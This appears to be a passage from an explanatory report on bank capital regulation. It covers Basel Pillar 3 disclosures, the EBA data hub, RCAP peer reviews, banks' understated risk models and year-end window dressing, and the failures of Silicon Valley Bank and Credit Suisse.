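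The hypothetical bank's totals would be €21bn, zero, €21bn and €42bn, so its models halve its RWA. The bank does not report its CET1 ratio under standard weights, but a reader can divide the €4.2bn of CET1 in KM1 by €42bn to get 10%. The reader can also check the reported RWA of €30.45bn, which is 72.5% of €42bn. Under the 8% minimum, the bank needs €2.44bn of capital instead of the €3.36bn required under standard weights. Without the last column, an outsider would need details of the bank's loans even to estimate that difference.

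CMS2, which banks publish twice a year, breaks down the credit risk comparison by asset class. Readers can use it to spot very low modelled risk weights for one kind of loan, which the output floor does not prevent and the totals in CMS1 can hide. National regulators decide which asset classes appear, so the breakdown is harder to compare across countries than the totals.

Regulators have copied the main template closely. SAMA has put it in the Saudi rulebook with nearly the same wording, and the British version, in the Prudential Regulation Authority's 2022 draft *Output floor disclosure instructions*, also follows the Committee's text. Baudino and colleagues compared large banks using published standardised figures of this kind.

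A large gap between the columns may mean that a bank's models are too optimistic or that its borrowers are safer. The bank must explain the main causes of the gap in an accompanying text, which it writes itself. CMS1 is most useful for deciding which banks to question more closely.

### Who reads the reports

Market discipline requires people to read the disclosures and act on them, and there is little evidence that they do. Pilková and colleagues used the web server logs of two large Slovak banks to study which pages visitors opened. The first bank's logs contained more than 10 million entries from 2009 to 2015. The traffic rate for quarterly Pillar 3 pages, roughly the share of visits that included them, fell from 37% in the first quarter of 2009, during the financial crisis, to 24% in the first quarter of 2015. The rate for half-yearly Pillar 3 pages fell from 17% to below 1%. Pages about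 the banking group were the most popular throughout.

The second bank's logs had over 35 million entries from 2016 to 2018. From both banks' logs, the researchers conclude that interest peaks in the first quarter of each year and that visitors care more about annual reports and other related information than about the required disclosures. Their figures for the first bank only partly support the second conclusion, since the quarterly Pillar 3 pages had more traffic than the annual reports in every first quarter from 2009 to 2015.

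The year-to-year changes may also mean little. Every reported percentage of 1% or more is a multiple of 1/24 for early 2012 and of 1/28 for early 2011. This suggests that some of the results describe only a few dozen visits, although the logs contain millions of entries. Banks in central and eastern Europe often belong to foreign groups, so their investors may prefer to read the parent's report. The logs also miss anyone who gets the figures from a data vendor.

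Share prices test more directly whether investors act on the reports. Researchers who compared Europe with Australia found no share-price reaction in Europe, where most banks released Pillar 3 reports once a year, after their annual reports. Australian banks released theirs every quarter, separately from the annual report, and investors reacted positively to higher capital and negatively to worsening credit quality. The difference suggests that timing matters, though the two regions differ in other ways. Investors in Australia also ignored changes in RWA and paid attention to total credit exposure instead, which raises doubts about how useful they find the many Pillar 3 templates that explain RWA.

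### From PDFs to a central data hub

Fixed templates are of limited help to an analyst who has to copy the figures from hundreds of documents. Most banks publish their disclosures only as PDFs, according to *BCBS consultation on standard format for machine-readable Pillar 3 disclosures* (2025), a note by the law firm A&O Shearman. In December 2025 the Basel Committee proposed that banks or their supervisors publish at least 60 of the 67 numerical templates in machine-readable formats. Anyone would be able to download the data for free without logging in. The Committee planned to finish the standard by the end of 2026 and apply it from 1 January 2029.

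The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency, already collects Pillar 3 disclosures from banks in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) in a data hub (EBA, 2026). Users can compare banks and dates on screen or download the data in bulk. On 28 January 2026, the agency said it expected to have the full data for June, September and December 2025 by June 2026.

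Small, simple banks are not yet in the hub. Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA discussion paper on Pillar 3 data hub process to SNCIs* (2026) describes the EBA's plan to prepare their disclosures from data they already send to supervisors. That would spare these banks a second set of forms and should prevent their public figures from differing from those their supervisors use.

The hub had some early technical problems. According to the EBA's *Pillar 3 data hub*, the agency's page of guidance for banks and users, in February 2026 the EBA had to correct a fault in how the hub converted other currencies into euros. In late March users could not view nine templates on screen, though they could still download the data. The figures can also be several months old, because the EBA expects quarterly reports within four months of the reporting date and year-end reports by the end of June.

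National rules can still differ when banks report in a common data format. Under the Basel Committee's proposal, total RWA would have the same label in every country, but the Committee acknowledges that its meaning "can be economically different across countries". An analyst could easily download the RWA of a Chinese and a British bank, but would still have to work out how much of the difference comes from the rules.

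### What the templates cannot verify

When a bank completes KM1, it ties each figure to a defined item, a currency and unit, a date or period, and a scope, normally the whole banking group. This prevents many of the mistakes a reader could make when comparing two banks, such as setting one bank's group-wide capital against another's domestic capital.

But a false number can satisfy all of these requirements. If the hypothetical bank fails to write off €1bn of bad company loans, it can still fill in every template, and the linked cells will match because they are all based on the same overstated equity. KM1 will show a CET1 ratio of 13.8% instead of 10.8%.

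The Basel rules require only internal checks on the disclosures themselves. A bank's board must approve a disclosure policy, and at least one senior officer must attest in writing that the bank prepared the report under the board's procedures. The EBA publishes the figures in its hub as banks report them, without recalculating them. The Basel Committee's proposal also leaves banks responsible for accuracy.

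National supervisors can look further, but their effort varies. The EBA examined how authorities supervised Pillar 3 between June 2023 and June 2025 and found that most had fully or largely built the requirements into their work. But A&O Shearman's *EBA peer review report on Pillar 3 disclosures* (2026) reports that one authority complied only partially and another received mostly "not applied" ratings because it had no formal method for assessing disclosures. The EBA's full report (2026) also describes an authority that did not consider non-compliance with some of the requirements a significant risk to financial stability and concentrated its staff on other topics.

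## How regulators check each other's rules and banks' calculations

A capital ratio can mislead because the country's rules depart from the Basel text or because the bank calculated the ratio badly. The Basel Committee checks for both problems through its Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP), which it set up in 2012. In peer reviews, officials from other countries compare a member's regulations with the Basel standards. In hypothetical portfolio exercises, many banks calculate the risk of the same loans or trades, and the Committee compares their results.

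### The peer review, step by step

A review takes about a year under the Basel Committee's *Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* (2025). The country under review first assesses its own rules. The Committee's Secretary General picks a team leader, usually a Committee member or an official of similar rank, and the Secretariat chooses experts from other members' central banks and supervisors. A team reviewing the revised RWA rules typically has six assessors. For the leverage ratio, a team of four usually reviews several countries at once. A team leader from the Bank of Japan ran the review of Britain's rules on large exposures, which limit how much a bank may risk on a single borrower. According to the BIS, that team relied on information from the British authorities.

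Two assessors cover each part of the rulebook. The first compares it with the Basel standard line by line and flags anything that is not clearly compliant. The second reviews the flagged items and drops those that differ in wording but not in outcome. The team sends the remaining list to the country and asks for explanations and data. It may also visit the country and meet local banks without their regulators present. Three or four other officials then check the draft report, and the Basel Committee approves it by consensus. The country under review can comment when the Committee meets but takes no part in the decision.

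A country may correct its rules during the review. The published grade reflects any amendment the country finalises before an agreed cut-off date. The Committee can postpone that date, ordinarily by no more than three months, if the amendment would materially improve the rules. These corrections may be the programme's most useful result, since a country has a strong reason to fix a fault before its peers publish it.

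### How reviewers price a deviation

Reviewers judge a deviation mainly by its effect on banks. They normally use a sample of banks that together hold at least 60% of the on- and off-balance-sheet assets of all the country's banks subject to the standard. If a deviation is quantifiable, they calculate how much it changes these banks' reported ratios.

Suppose the hypothetical bank with €100bn of assets is in the sample and uses the standard weights. Basel assigns a weight of 100% to its €30bn of company loans, but the bank's country allows 80%. The lower weight reduces its RWA from €42bn to €36bn and raises its CET1 ratio by 1.7 percentage points, from 10% to 11.7%. The reviewers ask for data that assume full implementation, so that a temporary phase-in does not hide the effect. Where they cannot get direct figures, they estimate from proxies, such as how many loans of the affected kind the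 banks hold.

Because of the output floor, two deviations can together change a bank's capital ratio even if neither would do so alone. Suppose the bank's internal models produce RWA of €28bn, and its country's version of the standard weights contains two faults that each lower standard RWA by €4bn, taking it from €42bn to €34bn. The floor is 72.5% of €34bn, or €24.65bn, and has no effect. Correcting one fault would raise the floor to €27.55bn, still below €28bn. Correcting both would raise it to €30.45bn and lower the bank's ratio from 15% to 13.8%. Reviewers therefore remove all the deviations at once when they set the overall grade for RWA.

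Other deviations can't be quantified, such as when a country has weak rules on how a bank governs its internal models or leaves out a Pillar 3 disclosure. For these, the team uses expert judgement, considering how many banks the deviation affects, how much of their RWA is involved, and whether the country omitted a provision entirely or only in part. For every deviation, the team also considers whether a fault that is harmless today could become important within about three years, and it is supposed to lean towards caution.

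### From deviations to a grade

| Grade | Combined effect of the deviations on financial stability or fair competition between countries |
|---|---|
| Compliant | None |
| Largely compliant | Limited |
| Partially non-compliant | Significant |
| Non-compliant | Severe, or the country has not adopted the standard |

The team grades each component of a standard and then the whole. It starts with a preliminary grade based on the quantifiable deviations. Non-quantifiable deviations can lower that grade but not raise it. Stricter rules elsewhere don't offset deviations. For example, a country that requires 10% capital where Basel requires 8% is still marked down for setting mortgage risk weights too low. As a guideline, the overall grade should be at most one notch above the lowest component grade.

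None of these definitions includes a number. A team can calculate that a deviation adds 0.4 points to the average capital ratio, but it must still decide whether 0.4 points is "limited" or "significant". The Committee acknowledges that every assessment ultimately depends on the team's collective judgement. So the grade is less objective than the calculations behind it, and small differences between countries' grades may partly reflect who was on each team.

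The third grade was called "materially non-compliant" until October 2025, when the Basel Committee (2025) renamed it to make the order of the grades clearer. The old name could easily sound worse than "non-compliant", which is the lowest grade. The new name also sounds milder, though only the name changed.

### The European Union's grade in 2014

The Basel Committee gave its most prominent low grade to the European Union in December 2014, when nine EU countries, including the United Kingdom, were members of the Committee. *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the European Union* (2014) graded eight of 14 components compliant, four largely compliant, one materially non-compliant and one non-compliant. According to A&O Shearman, the four largely compliant components were the definition of capital and calculation of the minimums, the standard approach to credit risk, the securitisation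 rules and the standard method for market risk.

The materially non-compliant component was internal models for credit risk. The reviewers objected mainly to how the EU treated loans to small businesses, larger companies and governments. The non-compliant component concerned derivatives. A bank's derivatives lose value when the counterparty becomes less creditworthy, and Basel's credit valuation adjustment (CVA) charge requires the bank to hold capital against this risk. EU law exempted certain derivatives from this charge.

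The EU received one of the top two grades on 12 of the 14 components, but its overall grade was materially non-compliant because it had not met some key provisions. Averaging the component grades would have produced a higher overall grade and hidden the failure on derivatives. The current one-notch guideline would also have kept the EU from a higher grade, since its worst component was non-compliant.

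On the same day, the Committee published its *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the United States*, which graded the American rules largely compliant overall but two components materially non-compliant. Bruegel's *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III* traces both of those grades to the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which stops banking rules from referring to credit agencies' ratings. It attributes the EU's two worst grades to lawmakers who altered the rules to favour bank lending to governments, other public bodies and companies. The main deviations in both places therefore came from legislatures, which the central bankers and supervisors on the Basel Committee cannot overrule.

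The European Commission defended the EU's choices in a reply that Mondo Visione, a financial news site, reproduced. The Commission argued that lower requirements for loans to small businesses help those businesses get credit and create jobs. It also pointed out that the Committee itself had decided in September 2014 to make major changes to the CVA charge for derivatives. This last point is a fair criticism of the standard, but the reviewers were assessing whether the EU had followed it.

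The rating agency Fitch expected full compliance to be difficult because fixing all the major faults would require changes to EU law, according to The Global Treasurer's *EU Could Struggle with Full Basel Compliance, says Fitch* (2014). Adopting the final Basel III reforms in full would also have required EU banks to have €135.1bn more capital, according to an EBA study's estimate reported in *CVA exemption in Basel III could save EU banks more than €18bn*. Keeping the CVA exemption would save them €18.2bn. When the EU prepared its new rules in 2021, an impact assessment published by the Council of the EU discussed the cost savings from keeping the exemptions. The resulting law also keeps a discount for small-business loans, according to the consultancy Grant Thornton, so the EU retained two of the policies that had caused its low grade.

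Opinions differ on how much these deviations matter. S&P Global Ratings considers that the new EU package improves some parts of the framework but does not fully resolve the divergence from Basel. It thinks that such deviations, in the EU and elsewhere, undermine global consistency. The ECB, which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, finds that deviations and stricter-than-Basel rules have a limited effect on total capital requirements. Both can be right, because a deviation that has little effect across a whole banking system can still have a large effect on a bank that trades many of the exempt derivatives. It also makes that bank's ratio harder to compare with an American or Japanese bank's.

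### Where the EU, the UK and the US stand now

The EU and the US last received capital grades in 2014, and the UK has none of its own. The Basel Committee's *RCAP Jurisdictional assessments* (2025) lists only two British reviews up to December 2025, on the net stable funding ratio and large exposures. The Committee graded the UK largely compliant in both. The dates of the coming reviews in the table are from the Basel Committee's *RCAP assessment schedule for member jurisdictions* (2025).

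| | Latest grade for risk-based capital rules | Leverage ratio review | Review of revised RWA rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Materially non-compliant (2014), the grade now called partially non-compliant | Due in the second quarter of 2027 | Due in the second quarter of 2029 |
| United Kingdom | None since it left the EU | Published in October 2026 | Due in the fourth quarter of 2028 |
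| United States | Largely compliant (2014) | Due in the second quarter of 2027 | Due in the second quarter of 2029 |

If the schedule holds, the EU's grade will be more than 14 years old when the Committee replaces it. The EU and the US have both rewritten or proposed to rewrite much of the law that the reviewers assessed in 2014, so the grades are a poor guide to the current rules.

The Committee also lists a member as non-compliant, the lowest grade, without a review if the member has not published final rules for every applicable component by a set date. That date was 1 January 2026 for the leverage ratio and is 1 January 2028 for the RWA rules. Once the member publishes its rules, the Committee changes the listing to "to be determined" until a team has reviewed them.

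So no member, including the United States, has the default grade for the RWA rules yet. Bautzer and Wilkes (2026), in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, reported in May that the American proposal had no implementation deadline. The missing deadline would not by itself trigger the default grade, which depends on when a country publishes its rules, not when they take effect. A country could avoid the default grade by publishing final rules in 2027, even if it gave banks until 2032 to apply them. But the reviewers would treat the extra years as a deviation and measure its effect as of 1 January 2028.

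In April 2026, the UK was still reviewing American and EU proposals before finalising its own rules on internal models for market risk, according to *BoE’s Bailey expects global consensus on FRTB internal models* (Devasabai, 2026). Waiting may bring the three sets of rules closer together, but a delay in one jurisdiction can then delay the others.

The Committee tracks adoption separately, using members' own reports. It reported that at the end of September 2026, three quarters of members had published rules for all of the final Basel III standards, and banks in 47% were applying the full set. The output floor and the revised rules on credit risk and operational risk were in force in around 85% of members, the CVA standard in nearly 70%, and the market risk standard in more than 40%. These percentages fit a count of 19 members, with the EU as one and Russia left out because it has not updated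 its entry since 2021. On that count, 47% is nine members. The Committee expects implementation to be nearly complete by the middle of 2027.

### What a good grade leaves open

A top grade means only that a country's rules match the Basel text. The reviewers do not check whether banks follow those rules, and they do not assess supervision, which the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank examine in a separate programme. Where Basel offers options, such as the two methods of weighting mortgages, the reviewers list a country's choices but do not grade them. The new RWA reviews do not reassess the definition of capital, which earlier teams assessed between 2012 and 2016.

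American banks have a different complaint. Carney (2025), in *ABA Viewpoint*, a column by the American Bankers Association, wants the programme to "recognize outcomes, not just check boxes". The banks have an interest in this change, because large American banks must hold more capital per €100 of assets than their rivals in Europe or Japan. A grade that counted total capital would probably raise the United States' score. Such a grade would also let a strict rule in one area make up for a lax one in another, so readers could no longer infer from it that any particular rule matched the standard.

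### Thirty-two banks rate the same borrowers

The Basel Committee has checked outcomes more directly by looking at how banks calculate RWA. Its *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) first used supervisory data from more than 100 major banks. Average risk weights varied considerably, mostly because the banks held different mixes of assets. This part of the variation was no cause for concern, since a bank that lends to riskier customers should have higher risk weights.

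To isolate the effect of the banks' models, the Committee then compared how 32 large international banks rated the same governments, banks and companies, so the mix of assets could not explain any differences. Each bank estimated the probability that a borrower would default and the share of the loan it would lose in a default, the two main inputs to the risk weight. Similarly, when several laboratories run one evaluation on the same AI model, the choice of model cannot explain any differences in their results.

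The banks ranked borrowers in largely the same order of risk but disagreed about how risky each one was. For example, one bank might put three companies' yearly chances of default at 1%, 2% and 4%, and another at 0.5%, 1% and 2%. The rankings are the same, so either bank's estimates would do for deciding which company to lend to first. But the second bank would calculate lower risk weights and need less capital for the same loans.

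The Committee estimated that these differences could move some outliers' capital ratios up to 2 percentage points above or below a 10% benchmark. At the extremes, two banks with identical loans and capital could report ratios of 8% and 12%, with the first bank's calculated RWA one and a half times as large as the second's. Most banks fell within a narrower range.

Estimates agreed most closely for companies and least for governments. One likely reason for the disagreement is that the borrowers in the test rarely default. If a group of governments has had almost no defaults in decades, banks can't tell from the record whether the yearly risk is 0.02% or 0.05%. Each bank has to make its own assumptions, so even better-run banks would disagree.

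### The trading portfolio exercises

The Committee ran a similar test of the models banks use to estimate how much their trading desks could lose if market prices move. In the first round, published in January 2013, banks calculated the risk of 26 hypothetical portfolios over 20 trading days. Most contained simple products. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) describes the second round, in which 17 banks from nine jurisdictions calculated the risk of 42 portfolios, including complex credit products. Supervisors visited six of the banks to find out why their results differed.

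For the two most diversified portfolios, the standard deviation of the capital requirement was 24% to 30% of the mean. If the mean requirement for such a portfolio were €100m, a bank one standard deviation below it would need €70m to €76m of capital. Results for single positions sometimes varied more, but some of those differences cancelled out when banks combined many positions. Banks' results typically differed more for more complex products.

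Most of the variation came from choices that the Basel rules allowed. One of the main measures was value-at-risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only 1% of the time. Banks calculated it from different lengths of price history and used different methods to scale a one-day loss up to ten days. When the Committee imposed common assumptions for the data period, the scaling and the calculation of the 1% cut-off, the variation in value-at-risk fell by about a third. The rest came from differences in the profits and losses that banks calculated for the same portfolio on past days.

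Banks also differed in how much credit they gave themselves for diversification. A portfolio is usually less risky than the sum of its parts, because some positions gain when others lose. For the portfolio that combined all the non-correlation trades in the test, the banks' value-at-risk models reduced the sum of the separate risks by 60% to 87%. If the separate risks added up to €100m, one bank would count €40m and another €13m.

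The second round also showed that a floor does not always make banks' results more comparable. For one class of complex credit products, the rules set a minimum charge to limit how low the modelled result could go. This floor varied more between banks than any of the modelled charges, because all the banks used their credit risk models to calculate it. The later output floor mostly avoids this problem because its standard weights do not depend on a bank's own estimates of default.

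These exercises measure how much banks' estimates differ and can't show which bank is right. If every bank underestimated a risk by the same amount, the results would look consistent. A low estimate could come from an honest choice or from manipulation. The Committee did not try to judge whether the models were correct or set an acceptable level of variation. It also did not want all banks to use the same model, because they might then react to a shock in the same way and make a crisis worse.

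The first two trading rounds led the Basel Committee to propose narrower modelling choices, more consistent approval by supervisors and better disclosure. It has not yet tested how well the final reforms work because, according to its *RCAP Thematic assessments*, members must first fully implement the changes to RWA. The 2013 results describe models from before the output floor, and a new exercise must wait for countries still writing their rules.

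## How banks distort the ratios and how regulators respond

The portfolio exercises of 2013 could not distinguish honest low estimates of risk from manipulated ones. Economists have tried to do so by testing whether a bank's estimates fall when it has more to gain from low ones. Capital ratios can also mislead when a bank shrinks its balance sheet for the reporting date, or when an accurate ratio does not reflect the risk that causes the bank to fail.

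### How large banks won the right to use their own models

Lall's *Reforming Global Banking Standards* traces how large banks successfully lobbied for Basel II to include internal models of credit risk. The Institute of International Finance (IIF), a Washington lobby for big American and European banks, began pressing for them in November 1997. Regulators were doubtful at first. Bank of England staff saw "significant hurdles" in 1998, and two Federal Reserve economists found that large American banks had much weaker rating systems than most people assumed. The Basel Committee's first proposal, in June 1999, gave the idea a few paragraphs, but its second, in January 2001, contained a full specification.

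In between, the IIF published a report urging the change and worked informally with the Committee's group on credit risk. A former chairman of the Committee had co-founded the IIF, and the chairman for most of the Basel II negotiations was a close friend of its managing director. Small banks joined the debate only after the second proposal. By then, one of their representatives said, the modelling approach was "already set in stone".

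The Committee had promised that Basel II would at least maintain the overall level of capital. But an American impact study found that minimum requirements would fall by an average of 15.5% at banks using the advanced models. An international study in 2006 estimated a fall of up to 26.7% for such banks and a rise of 1.7% for banks using the standard approach.

Lall calls this regulatory capture, meaning that the industry gained control of its regulator. The timing fits, but the Committee also had reason to want finer risk weights because banks were exploiting the crude classes of Basel I, so it could have accepted a weak argument in good faith. Either way, the banks that gained most from low risk estimates now supplied them.

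### Lower estimates where they save capital

Germany created a natural experiment when it introduced internal models in 2007. Supervisors approved each bank's models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years the same bank had some loans whose capital requirement depended on its own estimates and others with a fixed risk weight. The bank estimated the borrower's chance of default for both. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, compared these estimates using the German central bank's register of large loans. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in their sample applied to use models, but those 45 accounted for about half the loans.

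Suppose a company borrows from two of the 45 banks. Both must estimate its chance of defaulting within a year, but only one of them needs more capital if the estimate is high. For the same company in the same year, the estimates that determined capital were 22% to 29% lower than the ones that did not. For a typical borrower, this cut the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%. Yet the loans with the lower estimates had similar or higher losses and interest rates, which suggests that the banks knew about the risk and charged for it. Supervisors had approved the best-tested models first, so the estimates that determined capital should have been the more accurate ones.

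The researchers roughly calculate that the banks would have needed €34.7bn (76%) more capital for the modelled loans if they had used actual default rates. The period included a recession, when defaults can exceed even an unbiased long-run estimate. But the gap appeared in every year up to 2012, and the same banks' estimates for loans with fixed weights did not have the same bias.

The bias came mainly with new lending. Banks' estimates for existing loans hardly changed when those loans moved to the new system. For loans made in the year after the reform, the estimates understated defaults in 2010 by about one percentage point more than for loans made in the year before it. Behn and colleagues think banks used the discretion the rules gave them, and do not allege fraud. The gap was larger where banks could estimate more of the inputs themselves.

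Their result is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. When authorities start to use a statistical relationship to control behaviour, people adapt and the relationship tends to break down. A bank had good reason to make its default estimates accurate when it used them only to decide whom to lend to. Once lower estimates also reduced the capital the bank had to hold, the estimates became a worse guide to defaults.

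Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, looked for the same motive in the United States, where several banks often share one large corporate loan. They compared 15 banks' estimates for 14,870 such loans between 2010 and 2013 with the median estimate for the same loan in the same quarter. One bank's estimates of default risk averaged 25% below the median, and another's averaged 69% above it.

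Banks with less capital tended to report less risk. For each percentage point by which a bank's tier 1 ratio was lower, its default estimates were 0.07 percentage points lower. Across whole loan portfolios, the gap in these estimates between weakly and strongly capitalised banks reached about one percentage point, enough to change the RWA of a typical loan by 33%. If a bank lowers its default estimate from 1.5% to 0.8%, the risk weight falls from about 90% to 75%, and the 8% capital requirement on a €100m loan falls from €7.2m to €6m.

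The same bank also gave lower risk estimates when its capital was lower, which suggests the pattern is not just due to weakly capitalised banks being bolder and seeing less risk everywhere. The pattern was stronger for big loans, which affect the ratio most, and for loans to private companies, whose finances outsiders can't easily check. Weakly capitalised banks' estimates also explained less of the variation in the interest rates they charged.

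The American study has a weaker benchmark than the German one because it compares banks' estimates with each other and not with actual defaults. It can therefore show which banks were more optimistic than their peers, but not which were right. On average only 2.4 of the 15 banks reported on each loan, so the "median" was often just the midpoint between two estimates. Some of the banks were also still in a trial period, when their estimates did not yet determine their official capital.

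### Trading losses above the bank's own estimate

Trading desks offer a more direct test, because a bank estimates each day how much it could lose, and the estimate can soon be compared with the actual result. If a 99% value-at-risk estimate is correct, losses should exceed it on one trading day in 100, however risky the portfolio is. Regulators count these breaches and raise the capital requirement if there are too many. Under the rules at the time, the requirement was, in simplified form, the bank's ten-day value-at-risk times a multiplier. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) describes this multiplier as rising from 3 to 4 with the number of breaches.

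The penalty is fairly mild. A bank whose true value-at-risk is €10m needs €30m of capital if it reports that figure and has no more than four breaches in a year. The table shows how much it needs if it reports €8m instead, based on the multipliers that Begley and colleagues list.

| Breaches in the past year | Multiplier | Capital needed on a reported €8m |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 3.00 | €24.0m |
| 5 | 3.40 | €27.2m |
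| 6 | 3.50 | €28.0m |
| 7 | 3.65 | €29.2m |
| 8 | 3.75 | €30.0m |
| 9 | 3.85 | €30.8m |
| 10 or more | 4.00 | €32.0m |

If daily trading results followed a bell curve, the bank that understated its risk by a fifth would have about eight breaches in a year of 250 trading days. It would then need €30m of capital, the same as if it had reported its risk honestly. Until then, it would have held up to €6m less, perhaps when capital was hardest to raise. This calculation leaves out the closer supervision the bank would also face.

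Begley and colleagues collected 497 quarterly observations from large banks in the United States, Europe and Canada between 2002 and 2013. The banks averaged 0.54 breaches a quarter, close to the 0.63 that a correct model would produce. But the average was 0.09 in 2002–2006 and 1.52 in 2007–2009. When a bank's equity was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, it had 1.17 more breaches that quarter. The link was strongest when the financial system was under stress, which is when supervisors most need accurate figures.

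The crisis could also explain this result, by both draining banks' equity and making their models less accurate. The researchers controlled for shocks that hit all banks in the same quarter and for lasting differences between banks. They also compared banks at or just above five breaches, where the penalty begins, with banks just below. The first group had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter, supposedly because they already faced much of the extra scrutiny. This comparison is less convincing than the main result, since a bank with five recent breaches may also have a somewhat worse model than a bank with four.

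### Floors and limits on modelling

The Basel Committee responded to these problems in its 2017 reforms by giving banks less to estimate. It withdrew the most flexible credit models for loans to other banks and large companies, and ended the use of internal models for operational losses. A bank may no longer use an estimate below 0.05% for a company's yearly chance of default. That minimum would have removed little of the German bias, because the median estimate in the sample was 0.38%.

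The output floor reaches further, but it also leaves banks some room to lower their RWA. A bank whose modelled RWA are 80% of its standard RWA can lower them by another 9% before the floor has any effect. Standard weights remove the bank's discretion entirely, and American regulators propose to rely on them for credit risk, but a careful lender and a careless one may then get the same weight.

The remaining reforms would raise requirements only modestly for the largest banks as a group. *Basel III capital hit on G-Sibs jumps sixfold in H2 2025* (Mok, 2026) reports an estimated average increase of 1.8% in their tier 1 requirements, the highest figure since 2023. The increase could still be large for a bank that relied heavily on its models.

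### Shrinking for the reporting date

A bank can improve its figures without a model if regulators check them only once a year. The Basel Committee sets the capital surcharge for global systemically important banks with a score based on 13 indicators, including a bank's size, cross-border business and derivatives. Banks have reported most of these as of the last day of the financial year. The Committee's consultation *Global systemically important banks* (2024) reported evidence that banks temporarily reduce some of the indicators at the year-end to lower their scores, a practice the Committee called "unacceptable".

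Window dressing also affects banks that don't do it, because each bank's score depends on its share of the total. Suppose ten banks each have €10bn of some indicator, so each has a 10% share. If one bank cuts its amount to €8bn on the last day of the year, its share falls to 8.2% and the others' shares rise to 10.2%. This temporary cut could push another bank over a threshold and raise its surcharge.

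The Committee proposed to replace year-end values with averages over the year. The benefit depends on how often banks take a reading. Suppose a bank has €100bn of derivatives all year but cuts them to €80bn for reporting dates:

| What the bank reports | Average if it shrinks only on 31 December | Average if it shrinks on every reading date |
|---|---|---|
| Year-end value | €80bn | €80bn |
| Quarter-end average | €95bn | €80bn |
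| Month-end average | €98.3bn | €80bn |
| Daily average | €99.9bn | €80bn, but only by staying small all year |

A bank can get the full benefit under quarter-end readings by shrinking for four days a year, whereas daily readings require it to do less business all year, which is what the surcharge is supposed to encourage. The Committee therefore preferred daily averages, though it acknowledged that some items, such as assets without a market price, are hard to value every day. If those items were averaged less often, banks might concentrate their window dressing on them.

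The industry disputed the evidence. The EBF, which represents European banks, argued that the Committee's working paper treated every year-end fall as window dressing. Hedge funds and asset managers also reduce their positions in December, when trading costs more. Three financial trade bodies, GFMA, IIF and ISDA, also said the proposal lacked robust evidence. According to Retail Banker International's *Big banks called out for window dressing their balance sheets*, the Committee says it has evidence against the seasonal explanation and that the effect of window dressing can be material.

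Averaging would be an improvement whoever is right, because even if December is unusually quiet for innocent reasons, a December figure misrepresents how large the bank is during the rest of the year. The Basel Committee published its final amendments on 16 October 2026 and opened a consultation on the scoring method itself the same day.

### Accurate ratios that missed the danger

Two banks that failed in March 2023 had reported capital ratios far above the minimum without needing to falsify them. At the end of 2022, Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, reported a CET1 ratio of about 12%, and Credit Suisse, a global bank based in Zurich, reported 14.1%.

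Silicon Valley Bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost market value when interest rates rose. Accounting rules let a bank value a bond at its original cost if the bank intends to hold it to maturity. Suppose the market value of the hypothetical bank's €30bn of government bonds falls to €26bn. If the bank holds them to maturity, it still reports €4.2bn of CET1 and a ratio of 10%. If depositors withdraw their money and the bank has to sell all the bonds, it loses €4bn and the ratio drops to about 0.5%. The risk weight of zero remains correct, because the government never misses a payment. The Basel framework leaves this interest-rate risk mainly to supervisors' judgement under Pillar 2.

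At the end of 2022, Silicon Valley Bank had about $15bn of such unrecognised losses, nearly as much as its shareholders' equity. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it had sold $21bn of other bonds at a loss of $1.8bn. According to the Federal Reserve's review of April 2023, depositors withdrew more than $40bn the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100bn the day after. Together, these withdrawals would have been over four fifths of its deposits at the end of 2022. Regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

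American rules had also exempted the bank from the liquidity coverage ratio because it was too small. The Federal Reserve estimated that under its earlier, stricter rules the bank would have been about 9% short of the required liquid assets in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023. Those shortfalls could have served as a warning, but the required assets could not have covered the run. The Basel formula assumes that a bank loses 40% of ordinary uninsured company deposits in 30 days, and Silicon Valley Bank faced losing twice that share in two days.

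In calculating its regulatory capital, the bank could also leave out unrealised losses on bonds it might sell, an option that the largest American banks did not have. *Underwater* (Fuster, Paligorova and Vickery, 2026) finds that American banks systematically avoided selling bonds at a loss as interest rates rose in 2022–23, especially banks with this option. Slides from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia (2025) report that banks were three to four times as likely to sell a bond worth its book value as one worth less. Many banks also changed how they classified their bonds. *Book Value Risk Management of Banks* (2024) finds that banks reclassified $1 trillion of securities, and that this softened the effect of higher interest rates on their reported capital. Even an accurate ratio can therefore worsen banks' behaviour, because selling a loss-making bond reduces a bank's reported capital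 as well as its risk.

Credit Suisse had no such exemption. It had to meet the full set of Basel capital and liquidity ratios as well as stricter Swiss rules for systemically important banks. Its liquidity coverage ratio averaged 144% in the last quarter of 2022, although customers withdrew CHF 138bn, more than a third of their deposits, in that quarter. On 15 March 2023 the Swiss supervisor, FINMA, and the central bank said that Credit Suisse met its requirements. Four days later the government announced that UBS would take it over with state support. In a review that December, FINMA blamed the loss of confidence on a badly executed strategy, repeated scandals and management errors. Such problems affect capital and liquidity ratios only once they cause losses or withdrawals.

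### Simple rules against risk-sensitive ones

Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England argued in 2012 that regulators had made the capital ratio too complicated to work. In a sample of about 100 large banks before the financial crisis, they found that the simple leverage ratio predicted bank failures better than the risk-weighted ratio did. They argued that complicated models fit past data closely, but that the data cover too few crises to estimate rare losses well. A simple rule ignores some information but leads to fewer errors in using the rest. It is also harder to game and easier for an outsider to check.

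Behn and colleagues draw a similar lesson from Germany. Finer rules would be better if supervisors could verify what banks report, but a coarse rule may do more good where they can't. They quote the economist Edward Kane, who wrote in 1977 that controls and market adaptation "chase each other round and round".

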